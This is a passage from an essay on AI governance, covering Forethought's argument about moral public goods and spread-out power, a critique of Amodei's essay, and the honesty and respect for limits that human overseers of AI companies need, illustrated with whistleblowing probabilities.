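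Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* extends the argument to things that everyone values a little, such as less poverty or a lower risk of extinction. Suppose a million people have equal resources, and each values spending on a private project 1,000 times as much as the same spending on a shared one. Acting separately, they all spend everything on their private projects. If they all agree to fund the shared project instead, it receives a million times what each person contributes, so everyone ends up 1,000 times better off. With only 500 people, the same deal would leave everyone half as well off, so a small ruling group would reject it.

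Each of the million would still prefer to let the others pay. Forethought therefore wants power to be widely spread but not fragmented, with a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It doubts that social pressure would be enough, because pressure works best in communities of at most a few thousand. The result also depends on people's preferences, since with some preferences, spreading resources more widely would reduce spending on shared goods. But if Forethought is broadly right, how selfish people are may matter less than whether any of them can ignore the rest.

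### The values that rules still need

All these arrangements depend on people to write the rules and follow them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He is right that somebody has to be trustworthy, but this is a weak argument against regulation, because without regulation company executives would make the decisions, and their motives are no easier to check.

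Even market pressure relies on people's values. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. An executive might respond just to hire good engineers, but only if enough good engineers care about the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

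Overseers can disagree about population ethics, and even about how likely extinction is, but they need to be honest about what they find, even when a lie would help their employer or their cause. They also need to respect limits on power, which means accepting a legitimate decision they think is wrong and refusing to help anyone escape the rules, including someone whose aims they admire. These two values are the parts of moral agreement that concern which methods are ruled out and who may hold power. Overseers also need a little concern for strangers, because reporting a danger may end their careers.

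Good rules can reduce how many people need to have these values. Suppose five people oversee a company that is hiding a danger, and each has an 80% chance of being honest enough to report it. If they decide independently and one report triggers an investigation, the chance of an investigation is 99.97%. If three must report, it is 94%. If each has only a 20% chance of being honest enough, the figures fall to 67% and 6%, so even good rules need some honest people.

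Adding overseers gives little protection if they all defer to the same admired colleague, the danger Cremer saw in effective altruism. Choosing overseers from different professions and social circles therefore helps, even though they will agree about less.
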